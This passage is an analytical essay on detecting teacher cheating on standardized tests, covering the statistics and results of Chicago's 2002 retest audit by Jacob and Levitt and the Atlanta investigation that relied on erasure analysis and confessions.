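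This flexibility is sensible for catching cheaters, but it makes the number of false positives hard to predict. Suppose gains and suspicious strings are unrelated in honest classes, and "top few percent" means 3 percent. About six of the 7,000 classes would pass both cutoffs by luck on any one subject test, and up to 25 would do so on at least one of the four. That maximum falls to 11 classes if "few" means 2 percent and rises to 70 if it means 5 percent. Jacob and Levitt put 68 classes on their list of most likely cheaters, so the meaning of "few" matters a great deal. They presumably preferred extreme cases, which would make the real number of lucky classes lower.

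They gave the district a list of 129 classes, without ranking the classes in each group by how suspicious they were. District staff then decided which ones to retest:

| Group | Classes on the list | Classes retested |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely cheaters | 68 | 51 |
| Bad teachers suspected of cheating | 36 | 21 |
| Good teachers | 25 | 17 |

The budget explains some of the shortfall. Principals at schools with many listed classes also objected, so the district limited the number of retests at any one school. In a few cases principals and parents refused to allow a retest.

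Neither of these removed classes at random. A principal who knows about cheating has a good reason to refuse, though an honest principal with angry parents might refuse too. If the refusals came mainly from schools where cheating had occurred, the retested suspects would look more innocent than the whole list. If staff chose classes they already distrusted for other reasons, the statistics would look more accurate than they were. The limit per school also made schoolwide cheating harder to find, because it left out suspected classes at the schools that had the most of them. Jacob and Levitt acknowledge that they could say little about whether cheating clustered in schools, although at least two schools showed signs of cheating by administrators.

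A district could avoid much of this by putting the classes in each group in random order and working down the list. The classes it reached would then fairly represent the ones it didn't reach, apart from any refusals, which it could count and report separately.

### Splitting a fixed budget

How many places to give to controls depends on what the district wants to learn. If it wants to know whether its flags work, it needs a precise estimate of how much further suspects fall than controls. With s suspects and c controls, the typical error in that difference is

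√(σ_s²/s + σ_c²/c),

where σ_s and σ_c are the standard deviations of the drops in each group. Suspects' drops should vary more, because some of these classes cheated heavily and others not at all. Suppose σ_s is 12 points and σ_c is 6. If a district wants to judge a single class, it also needs to know how far honest classes can fall. An honest class that resembles the controls has a chance of 1 in c + 1 of falling further than all of them. For 117 places:

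| Suspects | Controls | Typical error in the average difference | Chance that an honest class falls further than every control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 7 | 2.5 points | 12.5% |
| 100 | 17 | 1.9 points | 5.6% |
| 76 | 41 | 1.7 points | 2.4% |
| 58 | 59 | 1.8 points | 1.7% |

The formula gives the smallest error when the group sizes are proportional to the groups' standard deviations, which here means 78 suspects and 39 controls. Chicago's split was almost the same, but the exact numbers matter little. If cheating makes a class's score fall by 10 points or more on the retest, even seven controls would be enough to show that suspects fall further on average.

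Accusing a particular teacher requires more controls. Only the 17 good teachers' classes had gains like those of the most likely cheaters, so an honest class in that group would have a 5.6 percent chance of falling further than all 17. If 20 of the 51 suspected classes had been honest, about one of them would probably have done so. Cutting the risk to 1 percent would take 99 matched controls, which would have used up most of Chicago's retesting budget. It is cheaper to use the retest to narrow the list and then look for other evidence, such as erasures or witnesses.

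Retesting randomly chosen classes can also show how much cheating the flags miss, but only if many are retested. Even if scores had fallen in none of Chicago's 24 random classes, the district could have been 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 12 percent of unflagged classes had cheated. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 random classes, none with a suspicious drop.

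But checking another suspect becomes less valuable as the list gets longer. Jacob and Levitt's earlier estimates imply that about nine in ten classes flagged with strict cutoffs cheated, but fewer than half of those flagged with loose ones did. If half of the next 41 suspects were guilty, Chicago gave up the chance to catch about 20 cheating classes by retesting controls instead. That is a large loss for one year. But without the controls, every school whose scores fell could have said the children did not try, and the district would have had no measurement to rebut that.

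A district that retests every spring may need fewer random classes each year, because it could combine several years of them as long as the second form and the testing conditions stayed much the same. It should probably keep picking some classes at random even after it knows how honest classes' scores change on a retest, because teachers who learn that the district only checks the largest gains can cheat a little less and avoid being retested.

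## Running the Chicago retest and reading its results

The 117 classes took their second test around the end of May 2002, three to four weeks after the first. Staff from the district's accountability office gave the test, guarded the answer sheets and were told to stress that the result would not affect the students. The district did not in fact use the scores to decide who went to summer school or who could apply to selective high schools, and it did not enter them in students' master files.

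Some of the children may already have known questions from the second form. In spring 2001, nine testing and education experts complained that the version Chicago was giving that year had already been used six times in six years, with the same reading passages and mathematics problems (Olson, 2001, *Practices Challenged*). Hansen, the accountability chief, said the district had no choice because the publisher did not release a new form every year (Duffrin, *Familiarity boosts cheating*).

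Duffrin also describes an early version of Levitt's analysis, in which reusing a test form raised cheating by 25 percent in reading and 10 percent in mathematics. Levitt put the overall level at about 2 percent of classes, so even the larger increase amounts to one more class in 200. The published version found no significant effect. Donald Moore, one of the nine critics, objected that the analysis looked only for systematic cheating by whole classes. He said teaching students even one item from the test could add one to four months to a reading score. On Chicago's scale that is roughly 1.5 to 6 points.

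If Moore is right, a teacher who had kept copies of all three forms could have protected her class on the retest by teaching a few questions from each. Familiar questions are less likely to make an honest class look guilty, although students who had already seen the May questions on a midyear test could score slightly lower on a fresh form. Reusing forms therefore probably made the 2002 retest miss some cheating.

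### How far the scores fell

Jacob and Levitt report the results in standard score points, counting only students who took all three tests (spring 2001, spring 2002 and the retest). They combined reading and mathematics for the random classes.

| Subject and group | Classes | Gain, spring 2001 to spring 2002 | Change, spring 2002 to retest | Gain, spring 2001 to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | | | | |
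| All Chicago classes | – | 14.3 | – | – |
| Most likely cheaters | 39 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Bad teachers suspected of cheating | 20 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | 19.4 |
| Good teachers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| All Chicago classes | – | 16.9 | – | – |
| Most likely cheaters | 36 | 30.0 | −10.7 | 19.3 |
| Bad teachers suspected of cheating | 16 | 17.3 | −10.5 | 6.8 |
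| Good teachers | 17 | 28.8 | −3.3 | 25.5 |
| **Both subjects together** | | | | |
| Random classes | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

On the reading retest, scores fell 16.2 points in the classes where cheating was most likely and 2.3 points in the randomly chosen classes. The difference of 13.9 points is nearly the 15 that a typical student gains in a year. Scores rose half a point in the good teachers' classes, which had also made large gains, so the suspected classes did 16.7 points worse by that comparison. This figure is probably a little too high because the good teachers' classes had made smaller reading gains than the suspected classes, but the excess drop is about a year's learning in both comparisons.

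Without the points they lost on the retest, the classes most likely to have cheated gained 12.6 points in reading, slightly less than the city average of 14.3. But the city average comes from a test that counted, unlike the retest. If these classes lost the same 2.3 points as the random classes for reasons unrelated to cheating, their real gain was 14.9. Their teachers seem to have taught about as much reading as other teachers, and the rest of the reported gain was false.

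The bad teachers' classes kept only 7.8 points in reading, which Jacob and Levitt call "truly dismal". Adding back the 2.3 points makes it 10.1, or about two thirds of a normal year. The real figure could be higher, because the spring 2001 scores may also have been inflated. If last year's teacher had added 5 false points, this year's gain would look 5 points too small even if this year's teacher had done a good job. An honest result will make a teacher who inherits such a class look incompetent, which gives her a reason to cheat too.

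Scores in the four classes named in anonymous tips fell by 6.8 points on the retest, but the classes still kept a large gain. With only four classes and no matching controls, the result could reflect light cheating, false tips, or some of each.

Losses were widespread among the suspected classes, so a few extreme classes don't explain the drop in the averages. Among the most likely cheaters' classes, the largest drop in reading was 54 points, more than three years' growth, and many others had very large losses. More than 80 percent of these classes fell by more than 7 points, as did almost 60 percent of the bad teachers' classes, and virtually none of the suspected classes rose. None of the 17 good teachers' classes fell by more than 7 points, and about a third of them rose.

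These figures limit how many suspects could have been innocent. With 17 honest classes and a largest drop of 7 points, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 16 percent of similar honest classes would fall further (1 − 0.05^(1/17) is 0.16). If f is the share of honest classes that fall that far, and h is the share of suspects that did, the share of suspects that cheated must be at least

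(h − f) / (1 − f).

For the most likely cheaters, this share is (0.80 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 76 percent, and for the bad teachers' classes it is about half. The true shares are probably higher, because 16 percent is a high estimate of f and some cheating classes would have fallen by less than 7 points. The calculation assumes that an honest class on the suspect list would behave like a good teacher's class.

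Jacob and Levitt write that almost all of the roughly seventy suspicious classes had substantial declines indicative of cheating. That is a little too strong if "substantial" means a larger decline than in any good teacher's class. By that standard, about 43 of the 59 classes with suspicious answer strings that took the reading retest, or nearly three quarters, had substantial declines.

### Why the mathematics results were less sharp

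In mathematics, scores in the classes where cheating was most likely fell only 7.4 points more than scores in the good teachers' classes, less than half the gap in reading. The bad teachers' classes fell further in mathematics than in reading, so the explanation for the smaller gap must mainly involve the classes with large gains.

The mathematics results were less clean than the reading results partly because of how the district gave the retest. A class suspected on any one of the three mathematics sections retook all three. If a teacher had tampered with one section, and it fell 16.2 points while the other two fell 3.3 points each, as in the good teachers' classes, the mathematics average would fall only 7.6 points. But when Jacob and Levitt looked separately at the sections where they had expected cheating, the results were still less clean than in reading.

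The selection's bias toward classes with large real gains probably mattered more in mathematics, where good teaching seems able to produce bigger gains. The good teachers' classes had gained 11.9 points more than the city's average in mathematics, but only 6.3 more in reading. A very large gain in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of cheating, and more of the flagged mathematics classes would have been honest, or would have made large real gains as well as cheating.

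Incentives may also have played a part, since only reading counted for school probation. The Chicago Reporter wrote in 2001 that cheating on the reading test had jumped 75 percent in the spring after the first schools went on probation, while cheating in mathematics had not increased. If cheating was rarer in mathematics, a class flagged there was more likely to be a false positive. This could explain the results for the most likely cheaters but not for the bad teachers' classes, whose mathematics scores also collapsed.

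### The children who had no reason to try

A teacher whose class fell 16 points could not blame the whole drop on the children knowing that the retest didn't matter, because the control classes heard the same announcement from the same kind of visitor and lost almost nothing. Hansen had told The Chicago Reporter that students rarely did as well the second time. Three or four more weeks of school should have added about a point and a half, so the random classes finished about 4 points below where they should have been. That shortfall includes the effects of lower effort, nerves and any difference in difficulty between the forms.

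Twenty-four random classes is a small number, but an earlier audit had a similar result. The Chicago Reporter described a year when the testing office retested 117 seventh-grade and 25 eighth-grade classes, and only a handful had significant losses. This evidence is less precise, because the testing director did not say what counted as significant.

Effort could still have differed between groups for reasons that the controls don't capture. A sixth grader who faced summer school had more reason to concentrate in early May than a fifth grader did, so the sixth grader's score could have dropped more when the stakes disappeared. If the suspected classes had been mostly in the promotion grades and the control classes mostly in other grades, lost effort would have explained some of the excess drop. The regressions described below compare classes within the same grade, and the large drops remain.

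It is harder to rule out that students in suspected classes cared less about the retest than other students of the same age. Children who had learned little that year might give up sooner on a test that didn't count. This is a far-fetched explanation for the most likely cheaters' reading scores, because low effort would have had to lower their students' scores by a year's worth of learning and everyone else's by only a few weeks' worth. It is more plausible for the bad teachers' classes, whose reading scores fell only 6.5 points more than those of the random classes. Students who give up leave blanks or mark bubbles at random, so the district could help settle this by comparing the retest answer sheets of suspected and control classes for blanks and for random marking, which person-fit statistics are good at detecting.

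Jacob and Levitt acknowledge that some of the teachers classed as good may have cheated in a way their method misses. Any of those classes whose scores fell on the retest would have made the suspected cheaters' drop look less exceptional. The honest teachers in this group were not necessarily good either. A class can gain a great deal in 2002 because its 2001 scores were unusually low, perhaps after a bad teacher or a disrupted test day. The students would keep their gains on a retest because they really knew the material, but their current teacher would deserve only part of the credit. Jacob and Levitt did not look into this, although they suggest using the same method to find and reward outstanding teachers.

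### Which signs predicted a drop

The retest let Jacob and Levitt check the equal weights they had given their four measures of suspicious answer strings. They ran regressions on 316 results, each for one class on one subject test:

change in score = Γ × (measures of suspicious strings) + subject effect + grade effect.

The change is from the spring 2002 test to the retest, and Γ is the set of weights the regression estimates. The subject and grade effects remove differences such as a harder retest form in one grade. A class could contribute up to four results, which are not independent, so the two economists widened their margins of error.

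They began with the combined statistic, ANSWERS. Classes in the top 1 percent of the city fell 14.2 points more than classes below the 90th percentile, with a standard error (the estimate's typical error) of 1.6. Classes between the 90th and 98th percentiles fell only 4.3 points more. There was no sign that drops were larger at the 95th percentile than at the 90th, so most of the large drops seem to begin very near the top. Low effort doesn't explain this well, because there is no obvious reason why the children who stopped trying in late May would be the ones whose answers had looked strangest in early May.

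Counting how many of the four measures were extreme worked better than adding up the ranks:

| Number of measures | Extra drop if they are in the top 1 percent | Extra drop if they are between the 90th and 98th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Two | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Three | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Four | 21.1 | 8.7 |

The large jump from three measures to four, which Jacob and Levitt remark on, is partly an effect of how the table works. A class with three measures in the top 1 percent will usually have its fourth in the top tenth, so both columns apply and the total is 15.9 points (11.3 + 4.6). The step from there to 21.1 is about 5 points, not much more than the other steps.

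Strange answers on a class's other subject tests added little to predictions of how far its score would fall on the retest. A class that was extreme on all four measures in all three other subjects fell only about 5 points more than a class with nothing odd in those subjects. Cheating on one subject often goes with cheating on another, but investigators learn far more from the answers to the test in question.

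The economists then let each of the four measures have its own weight:

| Measure | Extra drop, top 1 percent (standard error) | Extra drop, 90th–98th percentile (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions right, easy ones wrong | 10.4 (2.0) | 3.6 (1.2) |
| Overall similarity | 5.7 (2.4) | 1.8 (1.0) |
| Least likely identical block | 3.9 (1.9) | 2.5 (1.1) |
| Uneven similarity across questions | 0.8 (2.6) | −0.6 (1.1) |

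Suppose Room 12 is in the top 1 percent for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong, at the 95th percentile for its most unlikely block, and ordinary on the other two measures. The regression predicts that it will fall 12.9 points further than an unsuspicious class. If it is instead in the top 1 percent for the block and at the 95th percentile for hard and easy questions, the predicted difference is 7.5 points.

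This is awkward, because an identical block of answers is the most persuasive evidence. Anyone can see that something is wrong when 15 of 23 children give the same nine answers. But the regression predicts how far scores will fall, not whether anybody cheated. The block measure depends on one run of three to seven questions, so a teacher who changed only that run would be just as guilty, but the class's scores would fall little on a retest. The hard-right, easy-wrong measure adds up over every student and question, so it probably tracks the amount of tampering better. Jacob and Levitt do not give this explanation, but it would account for most of the pattern.

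The way Jacob and Levitt chose the classes may account for more of this result. They picked suspects mainly by the four measures combined, so a class with an extreme block of identical answers could get in with less extreme results on the other measures. This kind of selection can make a measure look more or less useful than it is. Jacob and Levitt warn that the weights may not hold for ordinary classes, but they still recommend giving more weight to students getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong, and less or none to uneven similarity. A district that took this advice would do well to check the new weights on another year's retests, since any set of weights looks best on the data used to choose it.

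The regression accounts for 46 percent of the variation in the retest results using only the two percentile bands for ANSWERS, plus subject and grade effects. The same caution applies to this fit, because the sample consists largely of the city's strangest classes and some of its cleanest. A good fit is easier to get in that sample than it would be across all 7,000 classes.

Jacob and Levitt also controlled for each class's original gain, to allow for regression to the mean. For every 10 extra points gained in spring, a class lost about 2 on the retest, the same one-fifth rate as in the Room 12 example. Among the control classes alone, the rate was close to zero. The 2-point loss therefore probably reflects cheating, since the teachers who had changed the most answers had both the biggest gains and the biggest drops. Honest classes seem to lose very little to regression to the mean over a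 few weeks, although 41 control classes are too few to measure this well. Controlling for the original gain lowers the estimated drop for the top 1 percent from 14.2 points to 11.9, which may be an overcorrection.

### From 29 classrooms to six teachers

In 29 classes, scores fell by more than one grade equivalent (about 15 points) on average across the subjects retested. That is twice the largest drop in reading among the good teachers' classes. The district sent these 29 classes for investigation, which included erasure analysis and school visits.

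Investigators could also compare the two sets of answers. In earlier years, Hansen told The Chicago Reporter, staff checked how consistently each student had answered similar questions on the two tests. It would be a little suspicious if one child could subtract fractions on May 6 but not on May 30, and very suspicious if twenty children in a class showed the same change. The staff also looked at erasures, and Hansen considered it a sign of cheating if 90 percent or more of the changes were from wrong to right. Stratfield's share was 89 percent, just below that threshold.

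These checks had seldom led to punishment. Marilyn Johnson, the school board's chief attorney, said in 2001 that it usually took an eyewitness to prove test cheating, and she could recall only two incidents that had led to discipline. In 1996 the district briefly suspended the principal and the curriculum coordinator at Clay Elementary after copies of the tests had reached teachers. In 2000 the principal of Carpenter resigned before a hearing on a 30-day suspension. Both cases concerned test security, and nobody had been dismissed for changing answers. In 2001 the district was trying to dismiss two teachers, for the first time in Johnson's memory.

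By late 2002 the board had investigated 14 schools, as The Chicago Reporter reported:

| Outcome | Schools |
|---|---|
| Dismissal sought (six teachers and one aide) | 4 |
| Principal to be reprimanded for lapses in test security | 3 |
| Exonerated | 2 |
| Still under investigation | 5 |

The table adds up to 14 only if the three schools with reprimanded principals are separate from the four with dismissals. The newspaper reported that about 150 classes were retested, but Jacob and Levitt, who had the data, count 117.

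Accounts differ on how many people lost their jobs. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported after four months of investigation that the district had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. These are presumably the same six teachers who, according to the Reporter, still only faced dismissal. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* mentions "some dismissals" among a substantial number of disciplined teachers. The New Republic's *Super Freak*, a review of Levitt's book *Freakonomics*, says the district fired about a dozen. Five schools were still under investigation in late 2002, so the number may well have grown from six to about twelve, but the earlier reports support only six.

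By the end of 2002 the board had sought to dismiss seven people, or about one for every four classes if the 14 schools were the ones with the 29 classes, as seems likely. The statistics could still be right about the other classes, since few honest classes should have dropped by as much as the threshold of one grade equivalent. But a large drop only identifies a class, and the board had to show what a particular adult had done. The two exonerations deserve more attention than they have received. The district may have meant that the scores fell for an innocent reason, or only that investigators found no proof, and the difference would matter a great deal to a teacher.

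Chicago's school system also accepted some embarrassment by letting Levitt show that its staff were cheating. He told The Chicago Maroon that the decision surprised him and that Chicago had little to gain from it. Officials in California, where he was spending a sabbatical, had not given him access to their test data.

### Did cheating decline afterward?

Jacob and Levitt wrote in December 2002 that if punishments followed, it would be worth estimating their effect on cheating the next spring. In Education Next they reported that a preliminary analysis of the 2003 results suggested cheating had declined, but they gave no figure. The New Republic repeats a figure of over 30 percent for the decline.

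A decline of that size would take Chicago from about 200 cheating classes to 140 or fewer. Chance typically moves a count of 200 by about 14, and the method's own errors add to this, but a 30 percent fall would probably still reflect a real drop in the number of classes that looked like cheaters. A drop would also be expected, because a district that had almost never punished anyone had just moved to dismiss six teachers. The Chicago Maroon quoted John Easton of the Consortium on Chicago School Research as expecting a very good long-term effect on testing.

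A drop in the number of suspicious classes does not necessarily mean that there was less cheating, however. Newspapers had by then explained that the district was looking for large gains and unlikely runs of identical answers. Teachers who had read them could switch to methods that were harder to detect, such as correcting different questions for each child or allowing ten extra minutes, and the statistics would show less cheating even if just as many teachers cheated. The preliminary analysis was probably also less reliable than the original estimates, because SCORE could not be fully applied to the 2003 results until students had taken the 2004 test.

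Random retests would have been a better check because they work no matter how a teacher cheats, as long as the second form is secure. But Chicago would have needed far more of them. After a 30 percent decline in cheating, a random sample of 100 classes would include about two cheating classes instead of three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Only three springs of Iowa test results came after the 2002 audit, which left little time to collect better evidence. *Chicago Schools Scrap Iowa Exams in Favor of Diagnostic Tests* (Bradley, 2005) reports that in August 2005 the district announced it was replacing the Iowa tests with low-stakes reading assessments, which students would take three times a year to give teachers quicker feedback. Teachers had much less reason to cheat on the new assessments, so honest results on them would not have shown that teachers feared a retest.

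## Proving tampering by interviews and confessions in Atlanta

Chicago's leaders invited economists to look for cheating in their own schools, but Atlanta's leaders spent about a decade defending scores that others doubted. A newspaper raised suspicions of cheating in Atlanta, and investigators appointed by the governor confirmed them mainly by persuading teachers to talk.

### The newspaper's analyses

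The Atlanta Journal-Constitution first questioned Atlanta's results in 2001, when almost half of the city's 68 elementary schools gained 30 percentage points or more in some grade and subject. In December 2008 the paper reported improbable gains on the state tests, and the state then audited that summer's retests. In fall 2009 the paper's *Are drastic swings in CRCT scores valid?* identified 19 Georgia elementary schools with extreme changes in scores between spring 2008 and spring 2009, 12 of them in Atlanta.

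West Manor's students went from 830th in the state in mathematics to first, gaining 90 points, six times the average. Peyton Forest's third graders scored among the lowest in mathematics, then ranked fourth of nearly 1,200 schools as fourth graders. Toomer's fourth graders had the state's highest English scores in 2008, then fell 58 points as fifth graders. The second half of Jacob and Levitt's SCORE is based on drops like Toomer's, in which the same children cannot repeat a high result.

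The newspaper put the odds of the leaps at West Manor and Peyton Forest at less than 1 in a billion. Even in a search through many schools that made 10,000 comparisons, the chance of finding one such leap by luck would be about 1 in 100,000. The odds cover only luck, though, and the district offered other explanations, including high student turnover, better teaching and smaller classes. Turnover is a fair objection to any comparison of averages, but the district could have checked it by comparing only the scores of children who took both tests.

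### The district investigates itself

Atlanta's superintendent, Beverly Hall, said she would ask two outside experts to explain the gains and publish both reports. Douglas Reeves, an expert on teaching, spent 30 to 45 minutes in each school, watched no lessons and wrote a favorable report, which the district put on its website. Andrew Porter, dean of the University of Pennsylvania's education school, repeated the newspaper's analysis and got almost identical results. He wrote that cheating could be one explanation and offered no other. According to Wilson and colleagues, the governor's special investigators, the district did not publish Porter's report and told the newspaper that it had no copy.

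They found a similar problem with the inquiry into Deerwood's 2008 retest, which Hall had cited in the school's defense. In July 2009 she signed a letter telling the state that an outside lawyer had finished investigating the charge and found no evidence of cheating. The lawyer had already warned Hall's deputy that the investigation was unfinished and the letter was wrong.

District staff also made a chart comparing each school's erasures with its 2008 and 2009 scores. Scores had not risen at many schools with heavy erasing, and Hall took this to mean that cheating was not widespread. She and her aides later conceded that the chart meant nothing if school staff had also cheated in 2008.

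Atlanta's targets made repeated cheating likely. If 60 percent of a school's students can really pass and the district raises the target by three points a year, the school must report 75 percent by the fifth year, and 15 points of that would have to be false. But the gain in the fifth year is only three points, which is too small to detect by analyzing gains.

In early 2010, after the statewide erasure screen, Governor Sonny Perdue ordered 35 districts to investigate their flagged schools, and 33 did so adequately. Atlanta's school board created a commission of mostly business and civic leaders. The commission hired the accounting firm KPMG to interview staff at 58 schools and Caveon Test Security to analyze the erasures.

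KPMG's interviewers did not have the state's erasure analysis, so they could not ask a teacher why her students had changed so many answers from wrong to right. Nobody confessed to them, but many teachers said they feared losing their jobs if they reported violations or missed their targets.

Caveon's statisticians compared the 58 suspect schools with one another instead of with the rest of Georgia, which can make cheating harder to detect. Under the state's own formula, which compared classes with the whole state, a fifth-grade mathematics teacher with an otherwise average class of 20 could correct about 34 answers without being flagged. If the comparison group instead averaged 4 wrong-to-right erasures per student, with a standard deviation of 4, she could correct about 97. Caveon used a different formula, but any comparison among suspects has this weakness. Its 12 worst schools were also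 the state's 12 worst, so the ranking was sound at the top, but it was much less useful for deciding where in the ranking the cheating stopped.

The commission reported in August 2010 that it had found no centrally coordinated cheating, and it recommended that the district investigate 108 educators further. Hall called the report a vindication. Four days later she referred the educators to the state's teacher-licensing body, in most cases citing only a high "Caveon index", a number that nobody at the district could explain to the special investigators. The licensing body could not act on that number alone, because someone other than the teacher might have changed the answers. The investigators called the referrals "unconscionable".

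### From erasure counts to confessions

Perdue considered the commission's work too limited in scope and depth. On August 26, 2010, he appointed former state attorney general Michael Bowers, lawyer Robert Wilson and former police officer Richard Hyde to investigate. The three could subpoena records and had help from more than 50 state agents. They conducted over 2,100 interviews and reviewed more than 800,000 documents.

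The investigators looked at 56 schools, including the 52 where the state had flagged at least 20 percent of classes. The other four had lower rates, and at least two of those came to their attention through allegations or tips. The investigators used the erasure data to decide whom to interview first, and they showed the figures to teachers and principals, who had never seen them.

Hyde started at Venetian Hills Elementary, where the state had flagged 75.4 percent of classes. According to Atlanta magazine's *The Big Break*, he came almost every day for weeks, ate in the cafeteria and talked to secretaries and nurses as well as teachers. One third-grade teacher loudly refused to speak to him in front of her students. Hyde took this as a hint to approach her somewhere else and later visited her at home with a female lawyer. With her own lawyers present, she described a small group of trusted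 staff who met in a windowless room to change answers, sometimes wearing gloves. She agreed to record conversations with colleagues.

Teachers had much better reasons to talk to Hyde than to KPMG's interviewers, who had asked people afraid for their jobs to report their bosses to a commission that answered to the district. Perdue and his successor, Nathan Deal, had said that teachers who told the truth should not face criminal prosecution. Bowers told Atlanta magazine that he and his colleagues also promised to help cooperative teachers keep their licenses.

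Those reasons could also produce false confessions. A frightened teacher might admit to something she hadn't done to avoid prosecution, or accuse a colleague to seem helpful. Some teachers fainted after leaving the conference room, and Bowers once slammed his hand on the table and shouted. A confession is stronger evidence when it contains details that others can check. At Parks Middle School, seven teachers confessed. One said he had cut open the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied the tests and melted the wrapping shut with a lighter. It seems unlikely that an innocent teacher would invent that, especially when six others also confessed.

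### Who had the answer sheets

Erasure counts are reported under a class's homeroom teacher, who may not have given the test or kept the answer sheets. At Morris Brandon Elementary, the only teacher flagged in 2009 was on maternity leave during the test. Wilson and colleagues also found that some students' answers had been changed without their teachers' knowledge, so they asked who had held the keys and when the sheets were out of the coordinator's sight.

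At Parks, the testing coordinator would not allow cheating. The investigators concluded that the principal arranged for him to be away, once by taking him out for a retirement lunch, so that teachers could get into his office. After the coordinator noticed that someone had moved things, a teacher began photographing the office so that everything could be put back in its place. At Gideons Elementary, staff took answer sheets to a teacher's house over a weekend and corrected the answers.

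Deerwood's 2008 retest had already shown why it matters who holds the answer sheets. Children visiting from other schools had the same teaching as Deerwood's own students but made ordinary gains. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that officials from each school had collected their own students' sheets. The main difference between the groups was therefore who had the sheets afterward.

### Testing the innocent explanations

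District officials had suggested that the erasure data might be wrong. The investigators and their expert, Gregory Cizek, went to the testing contractor's plant and had the contractor rescan some answer sheets, including a random selection. The new results matched the originals. The investigators and Cizek also counted erasures by hand on thousands of sheets and found more than the scanner had.

Luck was also a poor explanation for the erasures. The investigators quoted odds from the bell curve, which fits erasure counts poorly, but Atlanta's figures were so extreme that this hardly matters. The flagged classes at Parks averaged 11.9 standard deviations above the state mean. If classmates' erasure counts had a correlation of 0.10, that figure would fall to 7.0 for a class of 20, which is still far more than chance or ordinary resemblance among classmates would produce.

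Hall also told Perdue that the state had flagged some classes because of disabled students' tests, but she did not yet have the student-level data that would have shown this. She suggested that Atlanta's testing strategies might account for the erasures. Children taught to check their work do erase more, and this explanation is harder to dismiss from one year's data. If it is right, the erasing should continue the following spring.

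### Forty-four schools of fifty-six

In June 2011 the investigators reported that they had found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools. They named 178 educators, 82 of whom had confessed. Cizek told Education Week (2011) that it was "by far the biggest" case of cheating he had seen. The evidence varied a good deal from school to school:

| Evidence of cheating in the investigators' report | Schools |
|---|---|
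| At least one confession | 30 |
| A finding of cheating without a confession | 14 |
| No finding of cheating | 12 |

The investigators found cheating at 44 schools, including 43 (83 percent) of the 52 with the most flagged classes. This supports the state's screen but is not an independent check, because the investigators counted the erasures as part of their evidence. Someone confessed at 29 of the 52 schools. At eight others, including West Manor, the investigators named only the principal, who had not confessed.

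The figure of 178 also covers different degrees of blame. It includes 38 principals who, in the investigators' words, either were involved or "should have known". Six of them had refused to answer questions. Failing to notice cheating is a serious fault in a principal, but it is not the same as changing answers.

Some confessions were also weak. Jackson Elementary had few flagged classes, and the investigators looked into it only after hearing of possible cheating. One teacher there said she never prompted a student but might unconsciously have stressed the right answer while reading aloud. The investigators counted this as a confession. At Grove Park, by contrast, a fifth-grade teacher admitted that a week before the test she told her class "check your answers" would mean somebody had a wrong answer. Her students made the corrections themselves, so a handwriting examiner would not have detected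 the cheating.

The investigators positively cleared only one of the 12 schools without a finding, Morris Brandon. They interviewed nobody at two of the others, one that had closed and one with a single eighth-grade class.

Teachers who confessed mostly blamed the district's targets. Schools that met enough of them received bonuses of $50 to $2,000 per employee, but the investigators thought the money motivated employees far less than the fear of dismissal and public humiliation. Hall had replaced 90 percent of the principals during her tenure. One principal made a teacher crawl under a table at a faculty meeting because her students' scores were low. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011), another teacher said she had cheated for fear of retaliation and that the district was "run like the mob".

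Staff who reported cheating had reason to be afraid, and a district that acts only on confessions and punishes the people who come forward is unlikely to get any. One test monitor said he had seen teachers pointing to answers. An area superintendent told him to fill out his forms again without the accusation, and he later received a reprimand over another report. At Parks, an investigator hired by the district in 2006 concluded that someone had coached students on the actual question of a state writing test. He says Hall asked him at a meeting whether he had direct proof or a confession, but she denied attending it. The principal stayed, and that spring the share of eighth graders passing mathematics rose from 24 to 86 percent.

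### The monitored test of 2010

In spring 2010, with the erasure analysis in the news and state monitors in some of the suspect schools, flags fell across Georgia. The share of schools of moderate or severe concern went from 10 percent to under 4 percent, according to GPB's *Georgia Finds Fewer Erased Answers On School Tests* (2011). In Atlanta the change was much larger at some schools than at others:

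| School | Investigators' conclusion about 2009 | Classes flagged, 2009 | Classes flagged, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks Middle | Cheating, 7 confessions | 89.5% | 4.0% |
| Gideons Elementary | Cheating, 12 confessions | 88.4% | 25.0% |
| Venetian Hills Elementary | Cheating, 6 confessions | 75.4% | 1.5% |
| Cascade Elementary | No finding | 28.8% | 1.9% |
| Adamsville Elementary | No finding | 27.8% | 1.9% |
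| Morningside Elementary | No finding | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Morris Brandon Elementary | No cheating | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Sutton Middle | Not examined | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Rivers Elementary | Not examined | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Many principals said that publicity had made children afraid to erase. If so, children at Morningside, Sutton and Rivers, who heard the same news, should have erased less too, but the number of flagged classes at their schools rose slightly in 2010. The small rises may mean nothing, because these schools had few flagged classes to begin with and the state's threshold probably dropped a little once tampering inflated the average less. They are still evidence against a citywide fear of erasing. Regression to the mean would bring down some of the highest rates, but it could hardly explain the fall from 51 flagged classes to three at Parks.

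The investigators found direct evidence that the principal of Cook Elementary had coordinated cheating in 2009. The district then moved him to BEST Academy, which had no state monitors in 2010 because it had been clear of concern. The share of classes flagged for erasures rose from 3.9 to 19.4 percent at BEST, while at Cook, with monitors and a new principal, it fell from 40.7 to 5.0 percent. The comparison covers only one principal and two schools, and Cook got its monitors and new principal at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered more there. But children's fear of erasing does not explain the rise at BEST after he arrived.

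Scores also fell in 2010 at most of the schools with suspicious erasures, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) treats the drop in erasures as confirmation of cheating. As a retest, the 2010 test had one advantage over Chicago's because it counted, so nobody could attribute the lower scores to children not trying on a test that didn't matter.

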